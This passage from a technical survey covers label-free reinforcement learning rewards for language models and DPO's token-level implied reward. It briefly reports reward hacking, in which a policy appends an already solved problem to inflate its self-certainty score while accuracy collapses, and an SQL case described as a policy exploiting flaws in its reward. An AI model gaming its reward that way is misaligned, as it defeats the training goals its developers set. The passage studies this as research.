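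The first two depend on how concentrated the distribution is, not on which token the policy picks. A response that names Sydney and one that names Canberra therefore get the same score at the city's name, and their totals differ only because of the text that follows. Average log-likelihood does distinguish the two names, but it favors Sydney. Majority voting doesn't use token probabilities directly, but the most common answer among many samples is the one with the highest total probability across all wordings.

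In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the usual correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. They trained models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
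|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO with majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Both methods that use no correct answers come close to ordinary GRPO on mathematics, and Intuitor does better than GRPO on code despite training only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also report that self-certainty separated right from wrong responses more clearly after Intuitor training than after GRPO.

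*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied majority voting to the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions, the most common final answer became the label, and the model trained on 32 of the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although most of the other models in the study improved there.

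### Why accuracy can rise without any new information

A vote among the model's own answers contains no outside information about which answer is right. With 64 samples and the usual probabilities, Sydney gets more votes than Canberra as the capital of Australia more than 99% of the time. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong.

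He and colleagues work out what follows. Let $p$ be the total probability of responses that give the majority answer. If one round of training fully optimized the KL-penalized objective, with the policy at the start of the round as the reference model, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, Sydney's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three rounds, while Canberra's falls from 0.30 to 0.02. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005, which would make the factor $e^{200}$, so a penalty of that size does little to prevent the change. Real updates move only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 as long as that answer stays the same and each update raises its probability.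 *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof, which holds whether the favored answer is right or wrong.

The confidence rewards have a similar tendency. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that self-certainty and both forms of entropy reward make a policy less varied, under the simplifying assumption that every token in every context has its own adjustable parameter. For self-certainty, the proof covers training that follows the gradient of the score itself, whereas Intuitor uses the score only to weight updates. When Zhao and colleagues optimized the score directly, training collapsed.

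Concentrating probability in this way can still raise average accuracy. Suppose 45% of a model's sampled answers on a test are correct, but its most likely answer is correct on 60% of the questions. Here is one way this can happen.

| Questions | Share of test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after complete concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer is right | 60% | 65% | 100% |
| Most likely answer is wrong | 40% | 15% | 0% |
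| All | 100% | 45% | 60% |

Accuracy rises by 15 points, although the training corrects none of the model's preferences. It gains 21 points on questions where the model already favored the right answer and loses 6 on the others. Before training, a group of eight samples on one of these harder questions contains at least one correct answer 73% of the time. After training, it never does, so ordinary reinforcement learning that uses the correct answers for reward would have no correct samples to reinforce on those questions.

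Training raises accuracy overall if majority voting is more accurate than a single sample. But if, for example, the most likely answer is right on only 40% of questions while 45% of samples are correct, the same training lowers accuracy by 5 points. This can happen when wrong answers narrowly win the vote on many questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states a similar condition for its own majority-vote method: in every round, the vote must identify better answers than the model gives on average.

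Defenders of the method argue that pretrained models often rank the correct answer highest, even when they fail to give it reliably. Results in mathematics support this. Before training, a vote among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, compared with 46.7% for single samples. But whether a model ranks the correct answer highest depends on the model and the question, and checking requires the ground-truth labels that the method is supposed to do without. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer is often not the most common one on complex problems, where the majority may reflect a systematic bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

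### When the gains stop

Part of the early gain comes from formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence and counted its right answers on 500 MATH problems twice, once requiring the correct format and once ignoring it.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(Their text gives 235 for the last figure, but the counts in their table add up to 261.) A grader that required the format marked 28 more answers correct at step 20 than at the start, although the model actually solved two fewer problems. By step 40, it solved 30 fewer than at the start. With self-certainty and both forms of entropy, accuracy generally rose until about step 20 and then declined, sometimes to below its starting point. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical pretraining, kept improving,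 while models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model using fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often come before it rechecks earlier reasoning. These words tend to appear where the next token is uncertain, so a reward for certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps.

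Longer training runs can end much worse. Lu, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026). Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one late response, the model lists the divisors of 284 and checks them repeatedly, but omits 142 even though it has already computed 284/2 = 142. This response had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the response from the model's best checkpoint.

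This contradicts the more optimistic conclusion of Zhao and colleagues, that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents exploitation. When they used a frozen copy of the model as the scorer, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to each answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when they updated the scorer too. The later runs also used an up-to-date scorer, so updating it does not guarantee stability.

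Majority voting can also reward a model for being consistently wrong. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answers 0 to different science questions after 846 training steps. On one question, it correctly calculates 68.4 grams of sucrose but still gives 0 as its final answer. All the samples agree, so each earns the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

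He and colleagues tested whether better settings would solve this. They compared five rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training with correct answers, but it eventually declined under nearly every setting. The decline came latest with self-certainty and majority voting, and even the most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

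The starting model mattered more. Under majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions stayed stable. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. therefore suggest a short majority-vote run as a low-compute test of which model to train.

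Surprisingly, training was also more stable with less data. Runs with only 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behavior on those problems without changing it everywhere else. Updates may also stop, because GRPO's advantages are all zero once every sample in a group gives the same answer. The stability of small sets may help explain why *TTRL* did well, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

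One proposed remedy, from Lu and colleagues, still rewards confidence, but it sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and compares responses at ten levels of the ranking. A response must win at eight of these levels to beat another, and must beat at least three quarters of its rivals to earn a reward. This guards against a high average that comes from a few very certain passages, but a wrong response with high certainty throughout can still win. On 12 mathematics and science benchmarks, the final version of Qwen3-1.7B trained this way averaged 45.3%, compared with 43.5% for the best Intuitor checkpoint and 39.2% before training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an external tool to check the candidate answers. This adds outside evidence but requires a suitable tool.

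### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*TTRL* raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 83.4%, well above the original majority vote's 66.4%, and the accuracy of the vote itself rose to 85.2%. Looking at each question separately doesn't fully explain this result. If training only strengthened the model's existing favorite answer to each question, accuracy could never exceed that of the original vote.

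He and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in a more extreme setting. When they trained a model separately on single problems, 22 of 25 runs strengthened its initial preference, right or wrong. But training on problems that it consistently got wrong could still correct its answers to other problems. Training on 32 problems where nearly every initial vote was wrong still improved accuracy on two separate competition benchmarks.

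*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches. All questions share the same parameters, and in a typical batch, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. One wrong label therefore has little effect by itself. The effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the parameters in the same direction.

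Random errors don't. If each reward is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the expected update is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ times the update from correct labels. With 30% of the rewards wrong, it is 40% as large but points the same way. Errors with something in common behave differently. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the share of questions with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical sizes of the error and of the correct update for one question, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ how closely errors and correct updates align from question to question. As the batch grows, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, approaches

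$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

This is zero if the errors are unrelated, however common they are. If they align, no batch is large enough to remove it.

Wilson and colleagues measured the alignment on mathematics problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct updates had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the errors, it was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. In all five models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within the margin of error. In one batch, the combined update still made the correct answer more likely for 82% of the questions where the majority was wrong.

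The result gives much weaker support for rewarding confidence itself, because a preference for confident responses applies to every question and its errors therefore share a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found that such rewards fell measurably short. Even for majority voting, the agreement holds only for one update at a time, and training with correct answers still ended ahead over a full run.

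The defenders' case therefore depends on a second condition, that the model's errors are specific to individual questions. Wilson and colleagues expect this condition to fail for widely held misconceptions. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may also name Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey. All three errors push the model toward naming a country's largest city, so in a batch of geography questions they would reinforce one another. Mathematical errors are probably less alike, which makes mathematics a favorable subject for testing the method.

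## The reward implied by preference training, and how it divides among tokens

Preference training adds information that a model's own confidence lacks, because people or other models compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognize the misconception, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. The paper's method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The trained policy and the reference model together then define a reward for every token.

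### Deriving the reward

The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective. Let $\ell_\pi(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response $y$ between a policy $\pi$ and the reference model. For one prompt, the policy's score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big]$$

Now define a new policy $\pi^*$, which reweights the reference model's responses according to their reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

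The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the score turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the best score any policy can reach. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward:

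$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

(Anyone copying this from *From r to Q*, a 2024 paper with the same first author, should know that its summary of the derivation leaves the $1/\beta$ out of the exponent and prints $-Z(x)$ where $+\beta \log Z(x)$ belongs.)

In the Australian example, with a reward of 1 for Canberra and $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is $0.3e + 0.7 \approx 1.52$. The optimal policy gives Canberra a probability of 0.54 and Sydney 0.40, so their log-ratios are +0.58 and −0.42. Adding $\log Z = 0.42$ to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

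For real text, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. But $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the normalizer cancels. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and minimizes the following loss over pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

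$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)$$

This is the usual loss for training an explicit reward model, with the scaled log-ratio as the score. Each update raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the current scores rank the pair wrongly. A baseline that raised and lowered the probabilities without this weighting produced summaries that consisted mostly of the word "when".

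Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When they trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

### From responses to tokens

The scaled log-ratio of a response splits into one term per token for any two language models, so the split alone does not make the terms meaningful. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) work out what each term means when the policy is optimal.

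They allow every token to have its own reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and assume that labelers judge the sum. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best score available from state $s$, meaning the expected remaining reward minus $\beta$ times the remaining divergence. This is the soft value from the derivation of the endogenous reward, with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. Choosing one token is then a small version of the problem just solved. The payoff for token $a$ is its own reward plus the value of the state that it leads to, so the optimal policy again reweights the reference model's probabilities:

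$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, e^{\left(r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\right)/\beta}$$

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{\left(r(s_t,a) + V^*(s_{t+1})\right)/\beta}$$

In the second equation, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that token $a$ leads to, and $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. The term $V^*(s_t)$ does the job that $\beta \log Z(x)$ did for whole responses. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives the central result:

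$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Each token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in value it causes. This is an advantage, like the one *VinePPO* estimates by sampling many continuations, except that it assumes the optimal policy generates the rest of the response. If labelers care only about the finished response, the log-ratio of every token before the last equals the change in value. Two passes, one through the policy and one through the reference model, would replace thousands of sampled continuations, provided that DPO has brought the policy close to $\pi^*$.

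Over a whole response, all the values except the first cancel, which leaves the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. Comparing this with the earlier formula shows that $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$. The log-ratio also avoids one problem of the endogenous reward. Adding a constant to every logit at one position doesn't change the log-ratio, because it depends on probabilities and not on raw logits.

### Potential-based shaping

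Potential-based shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every partial response, and changes each token's reward to

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

A token that leads to a state with a high potential gets a bonus, and the same amount is subtracted from the next token's reward. If the potential after the last token is zero, the total reward of every response to a prompt $x$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(x)$. The new rewards therefore predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, even though the score of any single token may be completely different. Andrew Ng and two coauthors proved the result about optimal policies in 1999, and Rafailov and colleagues added the one about preferences.

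The DPO log-ratio is the original reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. This potential is useful for credit assignment because it moves credit from the end of the response to the tokens where the response's prospects changed.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that DPO can represent one member of every family of rewards that differ only by shaping. Requiring the reward to be a log-ratio therefore doesn't limit which preferences a model can learn.

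### A worked example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference model assigns equal probability to both options for each token. The reward is 1 for the response AC and 0 for every other response, and $\beta$ is 1.

We compute the values backwards from the end. After A, half of the continuations earn 1 and half earn 0, so the value is $\ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620$. After B, no continuation earns a reward, so the value is 0. At the start, the value is $\ln(0.5e^{0.620} + 0.5) = 0.357$. Subtraction then gives the log-ratios.

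| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | Reward minus 0.357 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 | +0.643 |
| AD | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| BC | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| BD | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 | −0.357 |

All three failures have the same total reward, but it divides differently between their tokens. In AD, the first token gets positive credit because it keeps success possible, and D gets negative credit. After B, the response has already failed, so the second token gets 0 whatever it is. GRPO would instead give both tokens of AD the same negative advantage.

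The division also depends on $\beta$. The next table repeats the calculation with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO code. It also includes the ordinary advantages under the reference model, computed from its success rates of 25% at the start and 50% after A.

| Token | Log-ratio, $\beta = 1$ | Scaled log-ratio, $\beta = 0.1$ | Advantage under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.263 | +0.069 | +0.250 |
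| C after A | +0.380 | +0.069 | +0.500 |
| D after A | −0.620 | −0.931 | −0.500 |
| B | −0.357 | −0.861 | −0.250 |

With a weak penalty, the optimal policy almost never makes a mistake, so a correct token is barely better than expected and an error loses nearly all the expected reward. As $\beta$ grows, the optimal policy stays closer to the reference model, and the scores approach the ordinary advantages in the last column. Even perfect DPO scores therefore measure each token's contribution relative to a particular reference model and penalty, rather than giving a single "true" division of credit.

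### When comparisons determine the token scores

Suppose that the comparisons cover every response, the training data reveals the exact probability of each preference, and the policy fits those probabilities perfectly. The token scores are then unique for a given reference model and $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues prove the main step in their 2023 paper. The comparisons fix the reward of each response up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both produced such rewards, with a difference of $f(x)$, then

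$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$$

for every response. The probabilities of each policy add up to 1, so $f(x)$ must be 0 and the policies are identical.

That proof concerns whole responses, but the probabilities of whole responses determine the token probabilities, and therefore every token's log-ratio. For example, the probability of C after A is the total probability of all responses that begin with AC, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with A.

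Real preference data, however, covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, usually with one label per pair, and each pair constrains only the difference between two sums. In the two-token example, suppose the data consists only of comparisons between AC and BD, and that these show a reward difference of 1. Here are three policies that fit the data exactly.

| What training changed | A | B | C after A | D after B | AC minus BD | Implied score of AD |
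|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | +0.380 | −0.620 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.380 |
| Second token only | 0 | 0 | +0.380 | −0.620 | 1 | −0.620 |
| Both, as in the true solution | +0.263 | −0.357 | +0.380 | 0 | 1 | −0.357 |

All three policies have the same training loss, but they differ in which token they credit. The first policy also gives a high score to AD, a response that fails. Comparing AC with AD would rule it out, because both responses begin with A, so the difference in score must come from the second token. Comparing BC with BD would rule out the second policy in the same way.

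Pairs of responses that share a long beginning are therefore especially informative about which tokens deserve credit, but preference datasets more often contain responses that were sampled separately and soon diverge. A comparison constrains only the gap between the two scores, so training can lower the probability of both responses, including the preferred one. With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the size of the scores depends partly on when training stops.

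DPO's loss applies the same weight to the log-probability of every token in a response, so the division of reward among tokens depends mostly on how the network generalizes from many pairs. As with GRPO, the updates roughly cancel for tokens that are equally common in good and bad responses, while tokens that appear mainly in rejected responses lose probability. The resulting token scores can identify real errors, but they measure association with being preferred. If better answers in the data happened to use more bulleted lists, the list markers would probably get positive scores too.

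### Do the scores find errors?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from the 2024 paper, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and made a second version with two errors, changing the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a "management position". They then colored each token by its log-ratio.

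The false salary and the false job title stood out, while most other tokens scored about the same in both versions. The second error still stood out even though it came after the first. Two other examples gave similar results, one with an invented "busted knee" in a post about running and one with an "iPhone" in a post about video cameras. In all three examples, the correct summary also had the higher total score.

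These examples are encouraging but purely qualitative, and the researchers call for a large-scale study. The errors were also easy to detect, since each contradicts the post being summarized. An ordinary language model would probably assign "250k" a low probability there too, and the experiment does not compare the log-ratio with raw token probabilities.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a clear counterexample in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They ran each sampled query and used the results to pair correct queries with incorrect ones. When the responses contained only queries, DPO lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models. In one of the failed queries from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a wrong token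 that never appeared in the training data got an exceptionally high score. One would expect this kind of failure when the data leaves the scores undetermined.

After DPO, 19.6% of this model's queries failed to run, up from 2.0%. Its accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the average score it gave its own outputs kept rising. Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. A simpler explanation for the rising score is that the average log-ratio over a policy's own samples is, by definition, its KL divergence from the reference model. It measures how far the policy has moved from that model, not whether the policy has improved.

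Adding written reasoning to the training data largely solved the problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution for each known query, and the researchers repeated both the initial fine-tuning and the DPO stage with these longer responses. DPO then improved all ten models. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.4% to 61.9%, compared with 58.8% to 59.0% without the reasoning. The DPO model also became better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the scores of individual tokens became more accurate.

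### Searching for high-scoring text

If the theory holds, the likelihood of a partial response under the trained policy already takes account of what may come next. Suppose that a program searches for the next $K$ tokens with the highest reward, including the reference model's log-probabilities and the value of the state at the end:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_{K+1})$$

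Substituting the token-level result gives $V^*(s_1) + \beta \sum_t \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$. The first term is fixed, so the search only has to find the most likely text under the policy, which doesn't require a separate value network.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial responses (beams) at every step and extends each of them. They used DPO models trained with three values of $\beta$ to summarize 256 new Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared these summaries with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers.

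Summed likelihood normally favors short text, so the growth in length is surprising. The researchers attribute it to over-optimization, meaning that a stronger search finds text that the learned reward scores too highly. The gain with five beams fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about token credit because beam search can also improve summaries from models without preference training, and the experiment does not test it on the reference model.

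### Using the scores to train another policy

A more demanding test is whether token scores help reinforcement learning. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, propose Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which first trains a DPO model and then uses its log-ratios as rewards for PPO. The policy $\pi$ starts again from the reference model and receives for each token

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

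The second term is the usual KL penalty. A small explicit reward model also scores the whole response, and the last token receives that score. This keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. Without that score, and with $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the optimal policy would be the DPO model itself, so the second stage of training would add nothing.

Zhong and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a large public set of preferences. They then moved the same rewards to different positions to test whether the division mattered. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks judged by another language model.

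| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO with an explicit reward at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, rewards at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, with the DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

In the last row, subtracting the sum of the DPO scores at the last token makes each response's total equal to the explicit model's score, apart from the KL penalty. The DPO model then affects only how the reward is spread over the tokens, not which responses score highest. Performance barely changed, so most of the benefit comes from shaping. A better reward model is unlikely to explain the gain, because the explicit model had only 1 billion parameters, while the one in the PPO baseline had 8 billion.

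In theory, shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can help a real training run get closer to that policy. PPO's value network often estimates values poorly, and rewards that arrive near the relevant token make PPO less dependent on those estimates. RTO reached PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data and continued to improve where PPO leveled off.

However, the comparison lacks a version that divides the same total among the tokens evenly or at random. PPO benefited from these scores, but some of the benefit may come simply from having a reward at every token. Zhong and colleagues mention, but do not test, an alternative by Chan and colleagues (2024), who divide the explicit reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. Others have trained the log-ratio on outcome labels to get rewards for the steps of a solution.

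Zhong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for token rewards. Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, a response is $H$ tokens long, and the reward is the log-likelihood under a powerful model. A learner that sees only the total reward for each response may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. With a reward for each token, it can abandon a partial response as soon as its probability falls below that of the best response, because further tokens can only lower the probability. If the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ and $\xi + 1$ is below $H$, this reduces the number of tries to $A^{\xi+1}$. With two tokens in the vocabulary, three positions and $\xi = 1$, four tries are enough instead of eight. But the argument assumes that the token rewards are exactly right, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 and $\xi = 1$, the reduced number of tries is still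 2.5 billion.

### Scores that change during training

RTO takes its scores from a finished DPO model. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked how the scores change during DPO training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 preference pairs and saved 15 checkpoints. Between early and late training, the sets of tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, overlapped by only 56%.

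Token scores must change during training, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and every log-ratio starts at zero. Early scores are small and mostly noise. Earlier work had found that DPO gives large scores to unimportant tokens such as punctuation and line breaks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this noise is limited to the early stage. Their evidence is that the ranking of tokens grows steadily more similar to the final ranking. But the final ranking matches itself by definition, so the growing similarity shows that the scores settle without showing that they favor the right tokens.

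Se-DPO uses the changing scores to weight tokens within the DPO loss. If $\hat r_t$ is a token's scaled log-ratio and $c_t$ its weight, the loss compares $\sum_t c_t \hat r_t$ for the preferred response with the same sum for the rejected one. Ordinary DPO sets every weight to 1. To choose better weights, Zhao and colleagues treat each score as a true reward $r_t^*$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the noise is independent from token to token, the weights that minimize the noise in the sum, for a fixed amount of signal, are

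$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The true reward and the noise can't be observed, so the method substitutes the size of the current score for the reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution for the noise. The second substitution has some support, since entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's score varied over the later checkpoints. A network with 16 hidden units learns to combine the two signals, and the weights in each response average 1.

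DPO's algebra relies on the values before and after each token cancelling in the sum. Unequal weights break this cancellation, so two rewards that differ only by shaping can rank the same pair differently. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the plain log-ratio as a practical convention.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A separate reward model chose the preferred response in each training pair. "Fixed weights" are weights the researchers computed once, about 4% of the way through training. The first two benchmarks report win rates, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

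| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| DPO with fixed weights | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large. Responses also became about 20% longer on AlpacaEval 2, but Se-DPO still leads DPO by 9 points after adjustment for length. Fixed weights had only a small effect, and Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that credit must evolve with the policy. That comparison is not quite fair, because the fixed weights come from a stage when the scores are mostly noise. Weights from a finished DPO run would be a better test.

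The fall on MT-Bench is harder to dismiss. In a second run with a different reward model, the overall score fell from 8.0 to 7.4. Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics, possibly because it gives more weight to tokens whose own scores are already large, which lets training enlarge those scores further. If some of them are wrongly large, the weighting makes the error worse, and a single wrong token does more damage in a calculation than in a story.

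## Where the implied reward misranks responses or fails to steer generation

The DPO reward of a response is a log-ratio, so it measures how much training raised or lowered the response's probability. Generation depends on the probability itself, so a trained model can score two responses in the right order and still be more likely to write the worse one. The reward can also misrank new responses, even when it ranks all the training pairs correctly.

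### High reward, low probability

Suppose the reference model gives a paragraph about Canberra a probability of $10^{-12}$, and training raises this to $10^{-9}$. The log-ratio is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. If the probability of the one-word answer "Canberra" doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, its log-ratio is only 0.69. The paragraph has ten times the reward, but the trained policy still writes it only about once in a billion attempts. Because no probability can exceed 1, a response that starts at 0.6 can never have a log-ratio above 0.51, however good it is.

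*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two measures of a trained model. Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response has the higher log-ratio, and ranking accuracy is the share in which it has the higher probability. If training raises the probability of the preferred response, Canberra, from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers that of Sydney from 0.6 to 0.5, the pair counts toward reward accuracy but not ranking accuracy, because Sydney is still more probable.

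Passing the second check can take a great deal of training. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model's log-likelihood for the rejected response exceeds its log-likelihood for the preferred one. DPO's loss on any pair starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at or below

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The table shows what this requires with $\beta = 0.1$.

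| Gap $c$ in the reference model | How many times more probable the rejected response is | Loss at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.659 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.127 |
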